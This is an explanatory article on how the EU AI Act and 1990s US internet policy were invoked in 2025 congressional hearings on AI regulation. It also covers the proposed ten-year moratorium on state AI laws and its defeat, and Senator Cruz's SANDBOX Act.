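# The EU AI Act as a warning against overregulation in the 2025 US congressional hearings

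## The EU AI Act and American internet policy of the 1990s

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, described the European Union's AI Act as the mistake the United States should avoid in regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Other Republican members of Congress and several hearing witnesses did the same, and they offered American internet policy of the 1990s as the model to follow. The comparison was used to argue for stopping the states from enforcing their own AI laws.

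### The AI Act as it stood in May 2025

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in all 27 member states directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators for the member governments and the European Parliament reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* describes it as essentially a product-safety law. It regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate toys or medical devices, with stricter requirements for riskier uses.

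The Act bans some practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting from a personality profile alone whether someone will commit a crime, building face-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school. Many of the bans have exceptions. For instance, police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a kidnap victim, but they must first get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, except in emergencies.

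High-risk systems are legal, and most of the Act's obligations concern them. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Chatbots and generators of synthetic media are subject to lighter transparency rules. Users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and generated images, audio, video and text must be marked as AI-generated. A spam filter falls into none of these groups, so the Act adds only a general duty for firms to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it.

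The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must run a risk-management process, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also give customers usable instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most Annex III systems must also be registered in a public EU database. Before it is sold, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements.

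Who carries out that check depends on the kind of system, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out:

- For seven of the eight Annex III areas, everything except biometrics, the provider checks itself. The procedure goes by the name of "internal control", and no outside body takes part.
- For biometric systems the provider may check itself only if it has fully applied the official European technical standards. Otherwise it must hire a "notified body", an independent certifier that a national authority has designated. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the certifier's place.
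- For AI in products already under EU safety law, the provider follows that law's own procedure, which for many medical devices means an outside certifier.

A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without new legislation from the Parliament and the member governments.

The Act covers an American company that sells employers in Germany a tool for ranking job applicants, because it applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Annex III lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so the tool is high-risk. The company has to appoint a representative in the EU, do the work described above and carry out the assessment itself. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product (the same mark that appears on European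 toys and chargers), enters the tool in the database and starts selling. No German or EU official reviews the tool before it goes on sale. After the sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. Employers that use the tool must assign someone competent to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. If the company added a feature that read applicants' emotions from video interviews, the feature would fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment.

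The Commission's first draft did not include general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Smuha traces their inclusion to the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these requirements.

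Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the model and test it with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must also notify it once they know they are developing such a model. They do not have to wait for permission.

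Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher figure applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower one. If the hiring-tool company had a turnover of €2 billion, a breach of the high-risk rules could cost it up to €60 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the limit would be €300,000. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, the Commission itself can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover.

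Very little of this applied in May 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the wording of the Act's final article, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, give the original calendar:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions; definitions; the duty of staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on national authorities; fines, except those on general-purpose model providers |
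| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses; transparency duties; fines on general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law |

So when the hearings opened, companies had to respect the prohibitions and train their staff, and the Act's fines did not yet back even those duties. The American seller of the hiring tool had more than a year before the high-risk rules were due to reach it. (The wait later grew: the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* records.)

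Apart from some exceptions, the AI Act limits national AI rules roughly as federal preemption limits American state law. It rests mainly on the EU's treaty power to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can cross borders. Smuha says it was motivated by gaps in existing protection and by the fear that member states would each write their own AI rules and split the market. The Act's first recital bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation." The Act does allow a member state to pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification and to give workers better protection when employers use AI, so the German customers of the hiring tool could face national rules on top of the European ones.

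### American internet policy in the 1990s

American internet policy between 1996 and 1998 consisted of a telecommunications law, a White House strategy paper and several shorter acts rather than a single statute.

President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996. Section 230, its best-known part today, shields an online service from liability as the publisher of what its users post, and also protects its good-faith decisions to take material down. It overrides conflicting state laws but does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Congress placed it in a part of the statute called the Communications Decency Act, whose main provisions instead restricted speech, making it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. The Supreme Court struck those provisions down on 26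 June 1997, in *Reno v. ACLU*, as a violation of free speech. Section 230 was not at issue in the case and stayed in force.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 heavily regulated local telephone companies, whose lines most households then used to reach the internet. An established company had to connect competitors' networks to its own, lease them separate pieces of its network, such as the copper wire into a home, at prices based on cost, and sell them its retail services at a wholesale discount. The regional Bell companies, the local monopolies left over from the break-up of AT&T, needed prior approval from the Federal Communications Commission to offer long-distance service in their home regions. The approval process included a 14-point test of whether they had opened their networks to competitors.

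Supporters of light-touch regulation most often cite the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House published on 1 July 1997. Its five principles were that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce, that any necessary government action should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment", that governments should recognise the internet's distinctive qualities, and that rules should work across borders. This was partly because technology and business models were changing so quickly that regulation would probably be outdated by the time it took effect, especially if it was written for one technology. The *Framework* also warned against applying sixty years of telephone, radio and television regulation to the internet, and described preventing such rules "before they take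 root" as a strong motive for the strategy.

The Framework did leave government a role. Where intervention proved necessary, its goals were to ensure competition, protect intellectual property and privacy, prevent fraud, foster transparency, support transactions and help settle disputes. On electronic payments, the Framework favored monitoring experiments case by case for the time being, but anticipated that the market and self-regulation might not be enough in the longer run. It also called for a predictable legal environment, since businesses and consumers were hesitating to trade online without one. It asked every state to adopt uniform legislation on electronic contracts, and asked state and local governments to agree on a simple common approach to taxing online commerce before doing anything further.

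Clinton turned the principles into orders the same day, in a directive printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents as *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997). It told the heads of federal agencies to let the principles guide any future action on electronic commerce, but dropped the word "minimalist" from the principle about legal environments. It then gave thirteen instructions, many with a twelve-month deadline. The Trade Representative was to seek agreement that no country would put tariffs on products and services delivered over the internet. The Treasury was to work with the states and foreign governments against new taxes that discriminated against internet commerce, and the Commerce Department was to make the governance of domain names private and competitive. The directive relied on industry codes of conduct for privacy, but was firmer on one point, telling officials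 to "ensure that means are developed to protect the privacy of children." It also called for rating systems and filters that parents could use, five days after the *Reno* ruling. The directive was an order to the executive branch, so it did not bind the states or private companies.

In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which for three years barred state and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access, multiple taxes on a single online sale, or taxes that discriminated against electronic commerce. States that already taxed internet access could continue, and ordinary sales taxes still applied to online purchases on the same terms as others. Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then for shorter periods from 2014, and made it permanent in February 2016. Throughout, the law covered only taxes and left states free to regulate what internet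 companies did.

Two other laws of October 1998 put new duties on online businesses. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. It also replaces inconsistent state law with a federal rule. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act made it illegal to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, but it also protected online services from damages for their users' infringements if they took the material down when a copyright owner notified them.

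The phrase "light touch" dates from the 1990s. In November 1998, a joint statement by the United States and Australia advised governments to avoid unnecessary regulation of electronic commerce and to rely on a "light touch" where regulation was necessary (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998).

### The comparison before the hearings

Cruz had objected to prior approval for AI well before 2025. Akin's *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI* (2023) reports an interview in which he granted that the technology carried risks but doubted that Congress understood it well enough to judge them. In 2024 he and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, wrote an op-ed titled "Biden Wants to Put AI on a Leash". (The transcript of the May 2025 Senate hearing misspells Gramm's name as "Graham".) According to Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*,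 the op-ed opens by praising Clinton's handling of the early internet and credits that hands-off approach with "extraordinary economic growth and prosperity." Praising Clinton let the two conservative Republicans present deregulation as a policy that a Democratic president had tried first, and contrast him with Biden.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, had already told a House subcommittee that Congress and the Clinton administration let digital technologies be "born free", while Europe "took the opposite path of heavy-handed technocratic mandates." He testified again in May 2025. A September 2024 opinion piece in The Washington Times attacked AI bills in California and Illinois and urged Congress to preempt such laws "as it did with internet taxes in 1998."

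Vice President JD Vance drew the contrast with Europe before its largest audience at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and credited American leadership in AI to an "open regulatory environment" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He invited other countries to follow that model and asked Europeans in particular to approach AI with optimism. He also suspected that large companies were asking for safety rules to protect their own position. He said this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", but that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

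Vance's European examples were the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He complained that the GDPR burdened small firms with endless compliance costs and had led some to block European users. He mentioned neither the AI Act nor the 1990s, but Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed it as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation.

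## The May 2025 hearings and the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

Cruz put the 1990s, which Vance had left out of his Paris speech, at the centre of a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) quotes him as wanting to beat China through innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." All four witnesses ran technology companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the AI data centre operator CoreWeave, and Microsoft president Brad Smith.

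### The Senate hearing of 8 May

In his opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) reproduces, Cruz said the country faced a fork in the road. It could embrace its "history of entrepreneurial freedom and technological innovation" or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe." He then went back to the early internet, when Washington had chosen a style of regulation that was "intentionally and decisively a light touch." Congress deregulated through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, he said, while Clinton pursued tariff agreements and treaties that protected American technology exports. In 1998 Congress added a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. (The 1998 ban was in fact for three years.)

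Cruz cited economic growth as proof that the policy had worked. By 2000, he said, the United States had seen five straight years of historic highs in productivity gains and investment growth and had become a top exporter of technology, while European countries had passed "heavy-handed regulations". The two economies were almost the same size in 1993, and the American one was now more than 50 percent larger. He attributed virtually all of that gap to technology and the shale boom. The shale boom was unrelated to internet policy, so even by Cruz's account technology regulation explained only part of the gap, and he did not say how much. He also cited a European Commission report that EU firms receive 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and said the report blamed the EU's "nasty regulatory approach."

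Finally, Cruz said that President Biden had tried to align American AI policy with the EU's. He argued that Biden's executive order on AI had laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications, and that state legislatures had followed its example. By this reasoning, a state AI bill was indirectly European policy. Cruz promised a bill that would create a regulatory sandbox, follow the approach that Clinton and the Congress of the 1990s took to the internet, and "prevent needless state overregulation." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) endorsed the internet comparison the same day.

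Cruz did not name the AI Act in his statement, and he objected to far more than that law. He called even official guidance documents on best practice "a wolf in sheep's clothing". He disagreed with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, should set standards for AI. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes; Altman thought it unnecessary but possibly helpful. Cantwell drew her own lesson from the early internet, that common standards such as HTTP and HTML had let everyone move faster. Cruz answered that "standards is often code word for regulations", and that European standards for the internet had "killed tech in Europe."

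He then said that state legislatures were copying the EU and gave the example of California's SB 1047, which he compared to a department of motor vehicles for AI models. (He called the bill "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature had passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it.) His question, which produced the hearing's best-known answer, was how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

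"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He talked about access to training data, building infrastructure and manufacturing chips in the United States, and being free to make products that people want, but said little about approval. He was also nervous about standards being set too early. Su agreed. Smith warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels", and Intrator said that a patchwork of rules would cause friction.

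Altman's position had changed. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, notes that he had openly embraced calls for regulation at a Senate hearing two years earlier. At the time, he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, a form of prior approval.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, spoke next and disputed the premise, saying he did not think anyone, even on his side of the committee, was "proposing a sort of European style preapproval." He asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good, though he had grown more afraid of it going too far. Earlier he had told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that a "risk-based approach to regulation" made a lot of sense to him. The AI Act is organised around the same idea, though neither Altman nor Klobuchar mentioned it.

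Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what specifically had gone wrong in Europe. Altman described an in-joke at OpenAI about launching a great new thing "not available in the EU", because the EU and a handful of other places had a "long process before a model can go out." He said users there would end up some months behind everyone else, but did not say which law required the process or which products it had delayed. Intrator feared instead that each part of the union would have "its own set of rules", which would make very large investments difficult. The AI Act was meant to keep rules from differing across the union.

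Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said that the EU had chosen to "regulate first and ask questions later." As evidence, she said the GDPR was already keeping the most capable models from Europeans. She then asked about the states, citing proposals from Republican Texas as well as California that she considered burdensome. Altman said it would be "quite bad" to comply with 50 sets of rules and preferred a single, light-touch federal framework. No witness disagreed when Lummis asked if any did.

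Two exchanges complicated the favorable account of the 1990s. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children between the early 1990s and the 2000s. "I would say not particularly," Altman replied. Moreno said he did not want to overregulate, but that Congress could not repeat the mistakes of an era in which children were harmed. Smith described another drawback of not legislating in his answer to Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. He said the United States had never adopted a national privacy law while Europe had adopted two, so most sizable American companies now followed European privacy rules at home because it was more efficient. If the country wanted to influence other countries' AI rules, he said, it needed a model to show them, because "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing." He suggested building support around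 Cruz's lightweight approach.

Cruz closed by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, "or some form of Federal preemption". The Senate Commerce Committee's record gives these answers:

- Altman was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but a single federal approach with a light touch "sounds great to me."
- Su said that an aligned federal approach with "really thoughtful regulation" would be very much appreciated.
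- Intrator agreed with both.
- Smith connected the idea to Cruz's op-ed with Gramm and to the internet precedent. Many details remained, he said, but it would help the industry if the federal government could lead, especially on "product safety and pre-release reviews".

The question combined two policies, a pause on state rules and a federal law to replace them. All four witnesses welcomed some kind of federal rules, but only Smith spoke in favour of giving the country time. The hearing had opened about three hours earlier with an attack on federal testing and guidance, but Smith also saw a role for federal reviews before release.

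### The House text

On 14 May, six days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium as part of the Republicans' tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The bill defined the last term broadly enough to include software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score or recommendation that materially influences a human decision. States could have kept their existing laws and passed new ones, but could not have enforced either during the moratorium.

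The moratorium would have exempted state laws that removed obstacles to AI or sped up permits for it, as well as general laws that treated AI in the same way as other technology doing the same job. The version that reached the House floor also exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties. Under these terms, New York City could not have enforced its rule that employers must get an independent bias audit before they use automated hiring tools, because the rule singles out such tools. An applicant whom a tool rejected because of her race could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law.

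The provision created no federal duties to replace the state ones. It came alongside $500 million in funding for the Commerce Department to modernise its systems with AI.

### The House hearing of 21 May

A subcommittee of Energy and Commerce held its hearing a week after the full committee's vote and a day before the House passed the bill. The AI Act itself was the main example of overregulation at this hearing. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, conceded that the Act was still being implemented but said it already had many of the GDPR's "innovation-chilling effects." He also worried that Europe would use it against American companies, which by his figures had paid 83 percent of all GDPR fines.

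John Joyce of Pennsylvania read the statement of the full committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky. Guthrie called the Act a "sweeping, top-down regulatory regime" and a "one-size-fits-all framework" that burdened start-ups most, then turned directly to the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators had introduced since January. He said Congress must not make "the same mistake that the EU has made". He did not want a "wild-west" either, and preferred laws aimed at a specific harm, such as the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed two days earlier and which requires platforms to remove sexual images, real or AI-generated, posted without the victim's consent.

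Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave the most detailed criticism of the Act. He said the EU had not first checked where its existing laws fell short, and had then classified too many uses as high-risk. He objected to fines of up to 7 percent of global sales and to the requirement that foreign companies appoint a European representative. He feared that the Act's disclosure requirements would expose trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones. As evidence of the American lead, he said the United States had produced 40 leading models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe. He also believed the Act's approach was spreading to South Korea, Canada and Brazil, which were considering similar laws, and to Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia, where bills resembled it.

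Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said American developers risked being squeezed between the "Brussels effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento effect" of state mandates. "Brussels effect" is an established term for the spread of EU rules to companies and governments elsewhere, and "Sacramento effect" refers to California's capital. Thierer repeated his argument that the internet had been "born free" and asked whether AI would be "born inside a regulatory cage". He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent for the moratorium.

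The 1998 act is a partial precedent for the moratorium. It left ordinary sales taxes in place, and the moratorium would similarly have left general laws in place and blocked those that singled out one technology. But the 1998 act restricted only taxes, while the House bill would have stopped states from enforcing regulation.

Marc Bhargava of the venture capital firm General Catalyst said that states had passed a patchwork of internet laws in the 1990s because there was no federal framework, and that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 then supplied one. Cruz had cited the act as deregulation, but Bhargava saw it as a reason for Congress to legislate. He recommended simple federal requirements on transparency and testing, written with start-ups.

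Several Republicans returned to the costs of European regulation during the questioning. Guthrie said that the American and EU economies had been about the same size in 2008 and that the American one was now about 75 percent bigger. Cruz, starting from 1993, had given a figure of more than 50 percent. Guthrie also cited a study that put the cost of complying with just one of the AI Act's requirements at €330,000, and said he feared a system in which developers sent their algorithms to "an FDA-style entity" for approval. Bhargava gave Article 10 as an example of a rule that went too far. As he recalled it, the article requires data to be relevant, representative, complete and "free of errors", and he said he had probably never seen a dataset without errors. Thierer, quoting a Wall Street Journal article, said that European businesses spend 40 percent of their IT budgets on complying with regulations.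 Russell Fry of South Carolina asked whether America was at risk of a culture of permission and "prior approval". Heather did not think so yet, but he said that the states were moving towards one and that Europe leaned that way.

The only witness who opposed the moratorium was Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. She began with people whom AI had harmed. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot, a system in Arkansas had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people, and another in Michigan had falsely accused 40,000 people of benefit fraud. She said about half of the state bills concerned deepfakes, and that states had acted on these well before Congress passed the Take It Down Act. She also rejected the claim that Colorado's AI law followed the European model. She said it required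 basic disclosures and impact assessments in high-stakes settings, which she called "the stuff of common sense."

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, challenged the economic argument. She accepted that Europe's technology laws were imperfect and that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business, but said of the Europeans that "at least they had the guts to do something". She called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false choice", a phrase also in the title of an article by the legal scholar Anu Bradford that the subcommittee added to its record. Trahan asked Bhargava what part skilled immigration, basic research and lenient bankruptcy laws play in innovation. He confirmed that research funding and immigration were key, and said immigrants or their children had founded 46 percent of Fortune 500 companies. She concluded that it was "false and disingenuous to blame the EU's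 tech regulation" for Europe's lack of technology giants.

Bhargava only partly agreed. He said Europe had fragmented markets and 24 official languages, but regulation had also hurt companies his firm had backed. They had sent auditors material on three models and waited more than a year without really hearing back. Still, he acknowledged that many factors had held Europe back, "not solely regulation." Bhargava favoured the moratorium with some reservations, and his firm had invested in Mistral, which he called Europe's leading AI company, but his assessment was much more cautious than the two chairmen's.

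Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, defended the moratorium. He argued that it made no sense to spend $500 million on AI for the federal government while a thousand state bills threatened to interfere. Large companies could cope with many different laws, he said, but two innovators in a garage could not. He told those who feared for consumer protection to "read the freaking bill", which left fraud and consumer laws in force as long as they did not target AI. He also said that "no one wants this to be 10 years" and that he hoped it would last only months. He wanted to bring everyone to the table before states grew attached to their own rules. He said this had already happened with privacy, and that states were now the main opponents of a national privacy standard.

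In response, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, pointed out in a statement that the task force's own report had recommended a study of preemption, and precise definitions and scope if Congress did preempt. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, said that Republicans had the order wrong and that national protections should come before preemption.

When Obernolte asked Heather about the moratorium, Heather said the US could learn from Europe, which would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. His answer gave both sides an argument. He was right that Europe fears a patchwork of national laws, but the AI Act replaces those laws with common rules. Germany cannot freely add its own requirements for credit-scoring software, but the seller still has duties to the people the software scores. The House bill would have blocked the states' rules for what Heather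 called a "timeout", without putting common rules in their place. General laws would have filled part of the gap, as Obernolte said, but they contain no duty to test a system or disclose its use in advance. Europe's example therefore supported the moratorium less than it supported a single national rulebook, which most of the people in the room said they wanted.

### The Senate version and the vote of 1 July

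The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The Senate planned to use budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. A plain ban on enforcing state laws was unlikely to qualify, so in early June Cruz made it a condition of federal funding. States that wanted money from a $42 billion programme to extend broadband would have to pause enforcement of their AI laws for ten years. He later rewrote the condition to apply to $500 million in new funding, though Cantwell maintained that the wording still endangered the original $42 billion. A state could now formally refuse the condition, but its rural areas might then have slower internet access.

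Republicans as well as Democrats opposed the moratorium. In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress in late June to drop the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect a 2024 law in her state, home of the country music industry, that banned the unauthorised use of AI to imitate a performer's voice. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, provided that they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said that this condition could nullify the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying that the language did not protect those who needed it most and that Congress should pass national laws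 on children's safety and privacy before it blocked the states.

Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell to strike the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once the compromise had collapsed.

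The comparison with Europe seems to have had little to do with the outcome. Republicans who opposed the moratorium were concerned about children, performers, the powers of the states and the lack of a federal law, and a senator could share any of these concerns and still think the AI Act a serious mistake. Democrats at the hearings had barely defended the Act, and Schatz had rejected European preapproval altogether. Moreno had raised the real difficulty two months before the vote, when he asked about children. Some Republicans liked the economic results of 1990s internet policy but did not want to repeat its record on child safety. Trump signed the tax and spending bill on 4 July without the moratorium.

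## The comparison in federal preemption proposals, September 2025 to December 2026

Three weeks after the Senate struck out the moratorium, the White House proposed a milder way to discourage state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommended that federal agencies withhold AI-related funding from states with burdensome AI regulations, but said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), defended the plan on 10 September before a subcommittee of Cruz's Commerce Committee.

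### The Senate hearing of 10 September 2025

In the official record of this hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Cruz based his argument mainly on the race with China. He mentioned neither the AI Act nor the 1990s, and came closest to discussing Europe when he asked how to resist "censorship regulations by foreign countries". He announced a framework for AI legislation with five aims, including preventing a patchwork of state rules.

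Cruz had also changed his argument against state laws. In May he had said that state legislatures were copying the EU. Now he objected to Colorado's AI law because it relied on disparate impact, the idea that a practice can be discriminatory if it affects groups differently, whatever its intent. He called this "a radical liberal theory". Kratsios agreed that Congress should preempt such laws. He said a patchwork of state laws favoured large technology companies, which had "armies of lawyers" to deal with it.

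The subcommittee's chairman, Ted Budd of North Carolina, said many had feared that Biden's executive order on AI was an "over-regulatory, European styled approach" that would suffocate start-ups. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their training and safety tests to the government, but not to wait for permission. Budd also credited the internet with years of growth and higher wages, without saying which policies had produced them.

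John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether a national AI law might include impact assessments, disclosures to users, standards for detecting AI-generated content and privacy protections for training data. Kratsios answered that rules should be specific to a use and a sector, since a medical diagnostic tool and a self-driving car need different ones. He said any attempt at a "singular AI regulation" would lead down the EU's path, which had produced "a pretty sad situation" for innovators there.

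In May, Republicans had mostly used the AI Act to argue against state laws. Kratsios used it to argue against a broad federal law. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Cruz that he wanted Congress to preempt the states. If Congress had followed both recommendations, existing agencies would have had to regulate AI in their own sectors. Kratsios thought they could, and he also promised to work with Congress on "common-sense, pro-growth protections" for workers, families and children.

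Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked who would decide which state laws were prudent enough for a state to keep its funding. Kratsios said the agency heads would. Peters then asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose money over its new laws against AI-generated sexual exploitation, and Kratsios replied that he did not control the agencies' budgets. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, said that states had stepped in to protect creative work because Congress had "proven incapable" of doing so.

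Cruz made the full comparison that month at Axios and Politico conferences. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* quotes him as saying that Clinton gave the internet a light touch while Europe chose a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach". He repeated his figures on the two economies since 1993 and said, "I think we are at a similar fork in the road." He was now using "prior approval" to describe what Europe had done to the internet, though at the May hearing he had used it for what America might do to AI if it followed the EU.

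### The SANDBOX Act

On the day of the Senate hearing Cruz introduced the regulatory sandbox bill that he had promised in May. The bill, whose text AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, would let companies test or sell AI products without complying with particular federal rules. The procedure has five steps:

1. A company applies to the director of OSTP. It must have a business in the United States or plan to set one up within 180 days of receiving its waiver agreement. It names each rule it wants waived or modified and explains why the benefits outweigh the risks to health, safety, property and fair dealing. The director can also apply on his own initiative, and other companies can then ask to use any waiver he obtains.
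2. Within 14 days, the director sends the application to every agency responsible for one of those rules.
3. Each agency has 90 days to decide about its own rules and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the director presumes that it does not object.
4. A company that an agency turns down can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to respond and can approve the waiver over the agency's refusal.
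5. The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks, and must report any harmful incident within 72 hours. The waiver lasts two years. The company can renew it four times, for a total of ten years, and the director must agree to each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement.

The bill covers federal agencies' rules, including guidance documents and rules that a statute requires them to adopt. It does not let the director waive a statute itself. Consumers would keep their rights to sue for actual damages, and the company would have to tell them that the product may not work as intended. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, and Congress could vote on them under a fast procedure that limits House debate to two hours.

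No clause of the bill preempts state law. The director would share information with similar state programmes and accept joint applications from companies seeking relief from both state and federal rules. A company selling a tool that ranks job applicants could be exempted from a federal agency's guidance on such tools and still have to obey Colorado's law. Cruz's framework treated the patchwork of state laws as a separate problem for other legislation.

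The bill addresses prior approval more directly than the moratorium did. A waiver can free a company from the "licensing, or authorization requirements" in a federal rule, so the bill could suspend prior approval where American agencies already impose it. Kratsios cited commercial drones as an example of what sandboxes can do. He said a pilot programme in Trump's first term had supplied the data for a new rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight.

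Democrats had doubts about who would be in charge of the federal sandbox. Cantwell asked Kratsios whether an "AI Czar" would be waving a wand and saying yes or no, and he replied that decisions would sit with the agencies. Under Cruz's bill, the agencies would decide first, but Kratsios's office, OSTP, would hear appeals. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, whose state had just launched its own sandbox, was not sure OSTP was the right place for a federal one.

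The sandbox is partly a European idea. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Wyoming and Arizona modelled the first American sandboxes on a financial technology programme that the United Kingdom started in 2016, while still an EU member.

### The House hearing of 18 September 2025

The House Judiciary Committee had already held a hearing on Europe that month. Akin's *House Judiciary Examines European Regulations’ Threat to American Tech and Speech* (2025) lists the British politician Nigel Farage among the witnesses on 3 September. When the committee's subcommittee on AI met two weeks later, California was the main example of overregulation. The title of that hearing included the phrase "a nationwide strategy or Californication".

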